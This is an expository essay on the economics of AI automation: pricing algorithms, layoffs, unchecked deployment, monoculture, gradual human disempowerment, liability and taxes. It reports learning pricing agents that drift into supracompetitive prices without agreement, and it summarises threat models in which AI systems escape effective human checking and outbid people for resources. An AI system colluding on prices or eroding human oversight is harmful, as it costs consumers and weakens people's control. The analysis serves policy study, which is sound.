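A firm may let an algorithm set its prices even if the algorithm chooses no better than a manager would, because rivals know how the algorithm will respond to them. Hadfield and Koh relate this to Thomas Schelling's insight that a person can gain in bargaining by delegating to an agent with different incentives.

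Two invented petrol stations show the effect on prices. Each station's margin is its price minus its costs, in cents per litre. Its daily sales, in hundreds of litres, are

60 − 2 × its own margin + its rival's margin.

If two managers set their prices at the same time each morning, each does best with a margin of 20 cents a litre when the other also chooses 20. Each station then sells 4,000 litres and earns $800 a day. If both chose a margin of 30 cents, each would earn $900, the most they could earn together. But if one manager chose 30, the other could cut his margin to 22.5 and earn about $1,013, so neither can trust the other to stay at 30.

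Now one station installs an algorithm that immediately sets the most profitable price in response to the other station's price. The remaining manager knows that if he raises his price, the algorithm will raise its own by a quarter as much. Raising his price therefore loses him fewer customers than before, so he chooses a margin of 21.4 cents. The algorithm then sets a margin of 20.4 cents. The manager's station now earns $804 and the one with the algorithm earns $829. Both prices have risen, although the stations have not agreed on anything.

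The effect is much larger if the algorithm matches the other station's price. The manager then can't gain customers from his rival by cutting his price or lose them by raising it. He chooses 30 cents, the algorithm matches it, and each station earns $900. Drivers lose about $350 a day per station, through higher prices and the petrol they no longer buy, while each station gains only $100.

The matching rule keeps prices high because nobody overrides it. A human manager at the second station would be tempted to cut the margin to 22.5 cents, and a rival who expected this would not set a margin of 30 cents. Human oversight of each price could therefore help drivers by making the rival less confident that the second station will match its price. A firm that wants high prices has a reason to automate pricing fully even if its managers cost nothing.

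Both rules also depend on the rival understanding how the algorithm will respond. If he thinks its price has nothing to do with his own, he goes back to choosing the best price given whatever it charges. He might learn the rule by changing his price and watching how the algorithm responds.

Algorithms can also reach high prices without anyone programming them to. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) in which independent AI agents learned to charge more than the competitive price in a repeated pricing game. One proposed explanation is that the agents explore too little. An agent that tries a low price at a bad moment may treat low prices as unprofitable and never test them again. When researchers forced agents to explore more, prices moved closer to the competitive level. Independent learning could therefore produce high prices without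 any secret agreement for regulators to find.

For evidence outside simulations, Hadfield and Koh point to Germany's retail petrol market, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017 and Assad and colleagues (2024) studied its effects. Higher margins after adoption don't by themselves show weaker competition, because an algorithm could also raise margins by predicting demand better. Stations with no rival nearby help to separate the two explanations. Better prediction should raise their margins too, but commitment should not, because they have no rival to respond to it. In markets with two stations, if both algorithms have learned to avoid price cuts, margins should rise mainly once both stations have adopted algorithmic pricing.

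Commitment can also hurt the firms that use it. Suppose the insurer and a builder can share a gain of $1,000 if they agree on the price of a repair. Each tells its AI agent to accept no less than $600. Either instruction would have worked against a flexible opponent, but together they rule out a deal and delay the household's ceiling repair. Hadfield and Koh warn that because people can choose an AI agent's preferences so freely, such bargaining could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

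Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that if pricing algorithms keep prices high, firms may take more account of the demand they destroy by laying off workers, but each firm may also have more to gain from automating. They leave the net effect for future work.

### When competition rewards keeping people

Competition can also raise the cost of mistakes, because badly treated customers can switch to a rival. In the earlier cost comparison, each error cost the insurer $500, and an AI system that erred on 11 percent of hard claims replaced the handlers. Suppose each error also loses the insurer an average of $100 in future business. The loss per error is then $600, and the error rate below which the insurer automates falls from 12 percent to 0.04 + 40/600, or about 10.7 percent. The insurer therefore keeps its handlers.

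This works only while customers can switch to a better insurer. If all the other insurers have dropped their handlers, a household that leaves after a wrongful refusal will probably be treated the same way elsewhere. Fewer households will then leave, and the $100 may shrink to almost nothing. So the industry can settle into either of two equilibria, one in which every insurer keeps its handlers and one in which none does. Which one it reaches may depend on who moves first.

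An insurer could also sell human decisions as a feature. At an AI error rate of 11 percent and $500 per error, a handler costs the insurer $5 more per hard claim than the system. If a household makes one hard claim every 50 years, promising that a person will decide it costs the insurer ten cents a year per policy. Many customers might pay more than that. But they can't see whether the handler reads the file or signs it after 72 seconds, so an insurer that breaks the promise can charge the same premium as one that keeps it. The offer may also attract households that expect trouble with their claims, which would raise its cost.

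People may be worth more to a firm when its rivals all depend on the same AI supplier. If that supplier's system fails, for example, only an insurer with practised claims handlers can keep paying claims and accept new customers. It can win more business if more of its rivals share the system. But the insurer has to pay to keep its handlers in practice even when the system works, and a rival without that expense can undercut it.

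In the layoff trap, by contrast, people keep their jobs when competition is weak. A firm automates only if s is greater than ℓ/N. If the AI system cost $45,000 instead of $25,000, s would be 0.1, and with ℓ at 0.3, no firm would automate in a market with three or fewer firms. With four or more, every firm would automate to some extent, although as a group they would do best if none did.

The prospect of automation can even deter firms from entering a market. Suppose entry costs $2.5 million and the firms in the market would split $12 million in profit equally if none automated. Suppose also that a fourth firm would trigger full automation, which lowers each firm's profit by $1 million. Three firms earn $4 million each. A fourth would earn only $2 million, less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. Without AI, it would have earned $3 million and entered. Workers keep their jobs, but customers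 have one fewer firm to choose from.

Falling wages can also keep people employed. If the $50,000 wage fell to $27,500 while AI still cost $25,000, ten firms would automate about 3 percent of their jobs instead of 47 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this remedy Pyrrhic because the workers who keep their jobs earn little more than the AI costs.

Their conclusion reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs. Suppose these workers earn 20 percent more than before and still spend half their income on the firms' products. Each automated job then adds 0.1 of a wage to the firms' combined sales. With s back at 0.5, the firms together would do best by automating 60 percent of their jobs, but ten rivals automate only 51 percent because most of the extra sales from each firm's automation go to its rivals. Competition would then lead firms to keep more people than is best for the firms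 together or for the workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this describes the present, because workers who lost their jobs in earlier waves of layoffs usually suffered large and lasting falls in income.

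## Harms that the firm does not pay for

When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it may lose a customer and pay some legal fees, but the household still has to find the money for its ceiling. Let φ be the share of the loss per error that the firm bears. The insurer then counts φL instead of L when it compares the AI system with a handler, and it drops the human when

p < q + h / (φL).

With the earlier illustrative numbers (q at 4 percent, h at $40 and L at $500), the threshold is 12 percent if the insurer bears the whole loss. If it bears half, the threshold is 0.04 + 40/250, or 20 percent. The threshold rises because the insurer still keeps all the wages it saves, while other people bear half the loss from each error.

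Suppose φ is 0.5 and the system errs on 16 percent of hard claims.

| Average cost per hard claim | Handler decides | AI system decides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the insurer | $50 | $40 | −$10 |
| To households and others | $10 | $40 | +$30 |
| Total | $60 | $80 | +$20 |

On 20,000 hard claims a year, the insurer gains $200,000 by dropping its handlers, and everyone else loses $600,000. This is over-automation from society's standpoint, which occurs whenever the system's error rate is between 12 and 20 percent. Below 12 percent, dropping the handlers also lowers the total cost, although households still bear part of the loss from the extra errors.

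The firm's share of the harm can also differ between types of error. Suppose the insurer loses the full $500 when it pays a fraudster and nothing when it refuses an honest household. A system that wrongly refuses 16 percent of hard claims then costs it nothing, while one that wrongly pays 5 percent costs it $25 per claim. The insurer would choose the first system, even though it makes about three times as many mistakes.

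### When unchecked deployment pays

A low φ also weakens a firm's reason to check what its AI system does. Catalini and colleagues build a model of this problem for the whole economy. They arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at 1. Automating task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with recorded knowledge, and firms automate the task if this is less than the wage w. Checking the result costs

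w × t(i) / S,

where t(i) is the time until an error would show and S is the checker's stock of experience. The delay matters even if the check itself takes ten minutes, because the checker remains responsible until the truth comes out. Firms pay for a check only if it costs less than a budget B. They therefore use AI unchecked on every task where i/K is less than w but the check costs at least B.

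Suppose w and B are 1 and errors take 10 × i years to show. With K at 0.5 and S at 6, firms automate half of all tasks and can afford to check 60 percent, so they check every automated task. If K rises to 0.9, firms automate 90 percent of tasks and leave the hardest third of those unchecked. If S also falls to 5 because people get less practice, the unchecked share rises from 30 to 40 percent of all tasks.

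Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They acknowledge that this is only a net figure. If AI could cheaply do half of all tasks and people could afford to check only the other half, the gap would be zero even though nobody checked anything the AI did.

In the model, automation spreads to every task as K grows, while the share of tasks that people can check stays limited by their experience, the checking budget and the delay. The proof follows almost directly from the two cost formulas, because K appears in only one of them. The model takes wages, the checking budget and the growth of K as given. It also assumes that people do less routine work as AI spreads, and that an AI system used as a checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks.

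The paper's larger claim, that the gap is "structurally destined to widen", is therefore a forecast. Computing power might also shorten the delay, for example by letting an insurer detect a wrongful refusal within days instead of years. Catalini and colleagues say society could invest in tools that do this, but in their core model the tools don't improve by themselves as K grows. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate whether the cost of checking will fall more slowly than the cost of automation.

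Their claim that competitive firms deploy too much unchecked AI is one of several extensions that they say they only sketch. In this sketch, a firm weighs the cost of checking against the share of the loss from unchecked AI that it has to pay. As that share approaches zero, the firm's reason to check disappears.

The $2 check in the earlier example prevents an average loss of $4.50 per claim when the system errs on 1 percent of claims. An insurer will pay for the check if it bears the whole loss and can see whether the handler really checks. If it bears only a quarter of the loss, the check saves it about $1.13, less than the $2 cost, so it skips the check, although this raises the total cost per claim from $2.50 to $5.

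A second reason firms check too little, according to Catalini and colleagues, is that one firm's checks produce tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free. In their formula, this problem disappears once firms bear the whole loss. But the formula treats each firm's effort as if it raised the total by the same amount, even though the model has so many firms that none can change the total alone. Taken literally, the model implies that no firm would pay for shared knowledge even if it bore the full loss from its own errors.

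### Errors that many firms make together

Firms can also harm each other by buying the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that ranks the applicants identically for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

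In a simplified example, two insurers each want to hire a fraud investigator. One of the three applicants would be worth $100,000 to either insurer, and the other two would be worth nothing. A recruiter ranks the strong applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the strong applicant is equally likely to come second or last. The table shows an insurer's expected gain.

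| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer uses a recruiter | $44,000 | $40,500 |
| Insurer uses the algorithm | $50,500 | $42,500 |

Each insurer does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it, and each earns $1,500 less than if both had kept their recruiters. The algorithm ranks the strong applicant last 15 percent of the time, and both insurers then miss her. With two recruiters, both insurers miss her only 12 percent of the time, because the second recruiter may notice her after the first has passed her over.

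Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a loss like this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, a ranking's top applicant must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. The algorithm in the proof is only somewhat more accurate than the recruiters. In the example, if the algorithm picks the strong applicant between 67 and 76 percent of the time, both insurers adopt it and are worse off as a result. Above 76 percent, both gain.

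This is over-automation as measured by the two firms' combined gains from their hires, which are all the model counts. Every employer may also reject an applicant whom the shared algorithm misjudges, and the firms have no reason to count her loss.

The size of the problem is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in markets that fit its model. It does not establish how large the losses could be in other models of monoculture.

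Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is about conditions in which nothing unusual goes wrong. The more familiar worry about monoculture is that a rare fault will affect every user at once. Suppose ten insurers each have their own system, with a 1 percent chance a year of a fault that causes 50,000 wrong decisions. They could all switch to one shared system with a 0.8 percent chance a year of such a fault.

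| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong decisions a year from faults | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong decisions from a single fault | 50,000 | 500,000 |

The shared system is better on average but much worse in a bad year. If faults in separate systems are independent, three or more insurers would have faults in the same year less than once in 8,000 years. With the shared system, a fault affects all ten insurers about once in 125 years. If the regulator's complaints office can reopen 100,000 claims a year, it would take six months to clear the claims from one insurer's fault and five years to clear those from all ten, so some households would wait years for money they need now.

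An insurer deciding alone doesn't see this danger in its own figures, where its risk of a fault falls from 1 to 0.8 percent. It also has little reason to count the extra waiting time its claims cause for other insurers' customers.

The Flash Crash of 2010, which Catalini and colleagues cite as a precursor, had a related cause. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and to a single large sell order, and within minutes it became very hard to trade US shares at normal prices. Investors who sold then could lose money whether or not they used an algorithm.

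### Losing influence one substitution at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a harm that could occur even if no AI system made a mistake. It argues that the economy, culture and governments now serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, even between elections.

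Kulveit and colleagues argue that people easily overlook how much influence they get from being needed, because nobody has seen a society that didn't need them. They note that consumer spending is about 70 percent of US output, and that pay for labour has been around 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, people would be needed less and would lose some of this influence. They would also find it harder to deliberately steer society, because strikes would threaten nobody and households would have less money to spend according to their values.

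Each step can make sense for the firm that takes it. Suppose 10,000 employers of equal size together pay wages equal to 60 percent of national income. If one of them automates all its work, the wage share falls by only 0.006 percentage points. The employer pays nothing for the small loss of human influence, so φ for this harm is practically zero. If all 10,000 do the same, wages disappear. In the layoff trap, firms lose sales because workers have less to spend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with who decides what firms and governments do.

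Besides competition, they expect other pressures to push employers to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, but a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to software. People and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

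People might try to use politics to protect their economic position, but firms that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that when people lose influence in one system, such as the economy, the other systems become harder to correct.

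Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. For the cultural side of this, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways thriving while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. They consider the risk of eventual disempowerment substantial, say it could end in human extinction, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

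The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people's work. Pensioners supply little labour, yet governments compete for their votes, so people can keep political influence after they stop working. But they might not keep it if almost nobody worked, because today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to become pensioners themselves.

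### Attempts to put the argument into a model

Researchers have formalised parts of this argument. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people:

human wages / (human wages + payments for AI labour).

If people earn $60 for every $40 paid for AI labour, the paper measures their power as 60 percent. If their wages then halve while payments for AI stay the same, it falls to about 43 percent. The paper finds that human power eventually collapses, but it assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI labour grows. The measure also leaves out votes and income from property, so a society that shared the profits from AI equally would still score zero if nobody earned wages.

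The only chart of the economic transition in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which draws on a model by Korinek and Suh (2024), shows wages rising and then collapsing before automation is complete. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that this is one of several scenarios in the model. If there is an upper limit to how complex useful tasks can be, automation eventually covers everything that people can do; otherwise, some work always remains for them.

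Nottingham cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), who argue that new jobs combine old mental functions in new ways. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, requires people to define a goal, read the output and decide whether to try again, all of which they did long before. If they are right, the continual appearance of new jobs is weaker support for the scenario without a limit than it seems. Nottingham also notes that firms have a reason to automate any work that still earns people significant wages. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages keep growing because enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, are reserved for people, though this reduces output somewhat.

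*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person instead of a whole economy. The AI system can only give advice, but its advice affects how much the person relies on it later. The paper aims to specify how the core loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* develops over time. As a simplified example, suppose a claims manager starts by checking half of the system's recommendations, and each year stops checking a tenth of those she still checks. After ten years she checks about 17 percent, although her formal authority has not changed. The paper treats the safety of advice-only systems as a claim that must be proved under stated conditions. One person's loss of control is still far from humanity's loss of influence, and explaining the latter would also require a model of how firms, voters and governments respond.

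*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose influence for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption. That assumption needs support, because AI development depends on power plants, chip factories, investors and governments. If these began to fail people badly enough to cause unrest, progress in AI might stall.

### Why poorly controlled AI may be bad business

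In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect firms to keep control of their AI systems because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the tendency of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI like a separate species.

The business argument is strong where customers and courts hold a firm to account. An insurer that can't predict what its system will do will pay for testing, monitoring and human review to avoid refunds, lawsuits and cancelled policies. It may even be more careful than is best for society. Suppose the insurer bears the full $500 per error and also loses $250 in future profit to an equally good rival when customers leave. The insurer then loses $750 per error while society loses $500, as if φ were 1.5. Its threshold falls to an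 AI error rate of about 9 percent, so at 10 percent it would keep its handlers even though dropping them would lower the total cost to society.

The failure of Zillow Offers in 2021, which Catalini and colleagues also cite, fits this argument. A pricing model systematically overvalued houses as the market changed. Zillow owned the houses, so it bore much of the loss, and the business collapsed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly enough for firms and regulators to adapt. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages, in which a method is invented, products are developed, early users adopt them, and people and firms later adapt. He emphasises the large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. An insurer might buy a system that does well on old claims and then need years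 to fit it to its policies, staff and legal duties.

Census data show that about 24 percent of US businesses use AI, which is consistent with slow adoption. But a few large insurers could automate most of the country's insurance claims without changing that figure much.

A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may bring far greater changes than the word "normal" suggests. If so, firms and regulators might not have time to adapt. But this doesn't refute the claim about incentives, because a firm would still lose money on a system it couldn't control if it had to pay for the damage.

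A more direct objection is that what counts as bad business depends on φL, the part of the loss the firm bears, rather than the full loss L. The system with a 16 percent error rate was good business for an insurer that bore half the loss, even though it raised the total cost. The business argument also barely addresses the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An insurer could have perfect control of its system and use it exactly as its owners want, while its former handlers lose their income and their influence over how the insurer treats households. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

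### Who pays, how soon, and whether the firm can go back

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when the firm bears most of the loss, errors show up quickly, and the firm can easily bring people back. For example, if an AI system sends hotel guests the wrong bills, they complain within days and the hotel can return the work to its staff. If the loss falls on people who can't complain, sue or leave, control may still benefit society, but the firm has little reason to pay for it.

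Delay can have the same effect as a low φ. Suppose the insurer will pay the full $500 per error, but only ten years later because the courts are slow. If it discounts the future at 10 percent a year, each error counts as a loss of about $193 today, and the insurer's threshold rises from 12 to almost 25 percent. It would therefore adopt the system that errs on 16 percent of hard claims. Before the insurer made its first payment, the system would make 24,000 more wrong decisions than handlers would have made.

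By then, going back might be too expensive. Suppose the insurer had to pay the full $500 immediately from then on. Handlers would cost $20 less per hard claim, saving $400,000 a year, which is worth $4 million today if the saving lasts forever. The insurer would rebuild its claims department if that cost $3 million, but not if it cost $5 million, for example because few people still knew how to decide hard claims.

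*Gradual Disempowerment*'s argument is strongest for losses that are spread so thinly that no firm pays for them, appear only after many firms have automated, and weaken the people who would have to reverse them. A government can order insurers to bring back claims handlers as long as it still answers to voters who want this. Timing therefore matters more for lost influence than for wrong decisions. People can use strikes and elections to reverse the change if they notice it while employers and governments still need them, but after that they may understand the problem and have no means of fixing it.

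## Liability, taxes and rules that require a human

While insurers still employ claims handlers, a government can give them reasons to keep them. It can make errors cost the insurer more, tax decisions that the AI system makes alone, make handlers cheaper to employ, or require a person to take part. If T is a tax on each claim that the system decides alone, the insurer drops the human when

p < q + (h − T) / (φL).

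The table uses the insurer that bears half the loss from each error. This insurer switches to AI when the AI's error rate is below 20 percent, although a threshold of 12 percent would minimize the total cost to the insurer and everyone else.

| Instrument | Term it changes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Full liability for errors | φ rises from 0.5 to 1 | 12% |
| $20 tax on each claim the system decides alone | T rises from 0 to $20 | 12% |
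| No employer payroll tax on handlers | h falls from $40 to about $37 | about 19% |
| Required human review | Adds the cost of a review to the AI option | Depends on what counts as a review |

### Making the insurer pay for its errors

If the insurer had to pay for every household's loss, its threshold would fall from 20 percent back to 12, so it would keep its handlers when the system errs on 16 percent of hard claims.

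The $20 tax leads the insurer to the same choice as full liability but gives it less reason to improve a system it already uses. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point saves the insurer $5 per claim under full liability but only $2.50 under the tax, because households still bear half of each loss.

Liability has to cover the handlers' errors too. If the insurer paid the full cost of the system's mistakes but only half the cost of its handlers' mistakes, its threshold would fall to 10 percent. It would then keep its handlers at an AI error rate of 11 percent, even though dropping them would lower the total cost.

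Liability also works only if people make claims. If only a third of wronged households recover their loss and the insurer loses nothing on the rest, the threshold is 28 percent, as it was when only a third of errors came to light. Courts could correct this by awarding triple damages, but firms and their clients can't always write such multiples into a contract. Bauer notes that US law treats unreasonably large agreed damages as unenforceable, while English courts have upheld a default interest rate four times the standard one.

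### Dividing liability between the maker and the user

The insurer usually buys its AI system from another company, which decides how accurate to make it. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) ask in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* how the law should divide liability between the maker of an advisory system and its user when a wrong decision harms someone else.

In their model, the maker is a monopolist that chooses the system's accuracy and price. The system predicts which of two states is true. If it predicts the good state, the user makes an effort to find out whether the risky action would gain anything in that state. She takes the risky action unless she learns it would gain nothing. If the system was wrong, the action harms an outsider.

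The insurer's system might flag a claim as fraudulent. Refusing the claim would be the risky action, and it may gain nothing even if the claim is fraudulent, for example because the insurer could not prove the fraud in court. A handler who discovers this pays the claim, which also spares the household a wrongful refusal if it was honest.

Suppose the system is wrong about 10 percent of the claims it flags, a wrongful refusal costs a household $1,000, and there is a 50 percent chance that refusing a fraudulent claim would gain nothing. Finding this out then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $50 of harm. If finding out with probability e takes effort worth $50 × e², the best choice is e = 0.5, which is what a user who bears the whole loss and knows the system's accuracy would choose.

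Because the user bears the whole loss, she will also pay as much for more accuracy as it saves, and the monopolist can charge her that amount. Full user liability therefore gives both of them the right incentives, as long as the user judges the system correctly.

If she thinks the system is wrong only 5 percent of the time, she expects her effort to prevent $25 of harm and chooses e = 0.25. Her mistaken belief also distorts how much the maker invests in accuracy, in a direction that depends on how her estimate responds to improvements. Suppose the maker cuts the true error rate from 10 to 9 percent. If her estimate falls from 5 to 3 percent, she will pay for two points of improvement and get one, so the maker invests too much. If her estimate falls only to 4.5 percent, she will pay for just half a point, so the maker invests too little.

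Moving some liability to the maker can help, but it also gives the user less reason to make an effort. If the maker bore a tenth of the loss in this example, e would fall below 0.25 unless the user came to believe that the system was wrong more than about 5.6 percent of the time. That could happen if the maker had been investing too much, because it would then choose a less accurate system. If the maker had been investing too little, the effect on accuracy is ambiguous, because the maker now pays for some errors directly but also knows that a more accurate system makes users less careful.

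Obidzinski and Oytana therefore justify sharing liability only under a certain condition. To apply the condition, a court would need to know how much users overrate a particular system and how their beliefs change as it improves. A legal minimum for accuracy would not solve the problem either, because it can't stop a maker from investing too much. The model also has a fixed decision rule for the user and only one seller, so competition between makers could change the result.

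European law has only partly shifted liability to the makers of AI systems. The European Union (EU) extended its Product Liability Directive to software in October 2024, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. The Product Liability Directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it would not usually help a household whose insurer had wrongly refused a claim.

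### Firms that cannot pay, and firms with insurance

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can pay. Suppose a small insurer has $5 million, and its AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that causes $25 million of wrong decisions. The average loss is $250,000 a year, but the owners can lose only $5 million, so their own average loss is $50,000. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and halves the chance of a fault would prevent an average of $125,000 in losses a year. The owners don't buy it because it would save them only $25,000.

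Obidzinski and Oytana assume that both parties can pay, but they cite a remedy from Hay and Spier (2005), who studied products that consumers use to harm others. Under that remedy, the manufacturer pays any damages the consumer can't. An AI supplier under the same rule would have a reason to charge the small insurer more if the insurer didn't install the safeguard.

Contracts between businesses, however, usually limit the supplier's liability. Bauer cites a benchmark of 16,140 business software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 99 percent cap liability at a multiple of the fees, and in 96 percent of those the cap equals the fees. Under that cap, an insurer that pays its supplier $1 for each of 100,000 claims could recover at most $100,000, even if a fault caused $25 million of wrong decisions.

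Insurance can ensure that victims get their money, but it may also weaken the firm's reason to avoid errors. Suppose the invented insurer buys liability cover that pays all but $100 of each loss, for a premium that doesn't depend on its error rate. It would then let the system decide hard claims whenever the system's error rate was below 0.04 + 40/100, or 44 percent. If the premium rose with the expected cost of the insurer's errors, the threshold would return to 12 percent. To set that premium, the company selling the cover would have to measure the error rate, which few households or courts can do.

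Some liability insurers have started to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A large firm without cover bears more of its losses itself, which raises φ, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. But in 2025, the Toronto company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. Such policies could encourage testing, because whoever sells them needs to know how well the system performed when the cover began.

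### Which taxes change the decision to automate

In the layoff trap, firms automate too much because each one ignores most of the sales its rivals lose when it lays off workers. Of the six remedies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task removes the problem. The table applies all six to the earlier example of ten firms, with s at 0.5, ℓ at 0.3 and k at 1.

| Remedy | Share of jobs firms automate | Share that is best for all ten firms |
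|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 20% |
| Basic income from general revenue | 47% | 20% |
| Tax on profits | 47% | 20% |
| Workers receive all profits | 44.5% | 20% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 35% in those five, 47% in the rest | 20% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 40 to 70 percent | 48.5% | 35% |
| Tax of $13,500 a year per automated job | 20% | 20% |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. A profit tax takes the same share of its profit either way, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Sharing profits with workers restores some spending, but workers spend only half of what they receive on these firms' products. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because it would recover only a small part of the money in extra sales.

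An agreement among all ten firms would work if they kept to it. But each would earn more by breaking it, and rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated. Retraining halves the gap between what firms do and what is best for them as a group, mainly by making automation less harmful. It closes the gap only if laid-off workers recover all their income.

The tax equals ℓ × (1 − 1/N), which is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. With ten firms, this is 27 percent of the $50,000 wage, or $13,500. An imprecise tax still helps. At half that rate, firms would automate 33.5 percent of their jobs and recover three quarters of the profit they lose by automating too much, provided the government returned the revenue to them in a way that didn't depend on how much they automated.

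The tax revenue could also pay for retraining, which would lower the tax needed in later years. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the tax to become useless if automation gets so cheap that firms would do best to replace every worker even if they acted together. The remaining problem would be former workers' lack of wages, and for that the two researchers favour a basic income funded by taxing profits.

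That ranking applies only to lost demand. Earlier, ℓ was 0.018 for insurers because households spend little of their income on insurance. At that value, the corrective tax would be $810 a year for each of the 16 or so handlers who decide the hard claims, or about 65 cents per claim, compared with the $20 per claim needed to correct the harm from wrong decisions. A tax designed for the layoff trap would therefore hardly change how insurers treat households.

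The tax also needs a definition of an automated job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records, which rivals can't see. But an insurer that had never employed claims handlers would have no layoffs to record, so officials would have to estimate how many it would otherwise have hired.

### Existing taxes on labour and equipment

Before adding a tax on automation, a government could stop favouring it in the tax code. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that US taxes took about 25 to 33 percent of the return to labour but, after the 2017 tax reform, only about 5 percent of the return to equipment and software. They concluded that firms were automating more than was best for society, and that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent.

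The difference arose partly because firms could deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they bought it. Congress had scheduled this deduction to shrink from 2023, but a law of July 2025 restored it permanently for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. The law also let firms immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development. The tax advantage that Acemoglu and colleagues criticised is therefore still in place.

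It matters less for an insurer that rents its AI system. A fee of $1 per claim is an ordinary business expense, so under either law the insurer can deduct it at once, just as it deducts its handlers' wages. The remaining tax difference is the payroll tax, which US employers pay at 7.65 percent on most wages. That is about $2.84 of a $40 review if the rest is all pay. Removing the tax would lower the insurer's threshold only from 20 percent to about 19 percent. Over time, cutting the income tax that handlers pay could lower the threshold further, if they accepted lower wages in return.

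### Laws that require a person

A law can require human involvement instead of changing prices. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

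An insurer that relied on the contract exception could therefore let its system refuse claims and provide a person only when a household asked for one. Households that didn't know the refusal was wrong might never ask. But an insurer can't avoid Article 22 just by having somebody sign the system's decisions. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The court considered who had real authority over the loan, not just who could formally refuse it.

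Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

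The high-risk list includes systems for hiring and firing, assessing people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include deciding home insurance claims, so the invented insurer would fall outside Article 14. The high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

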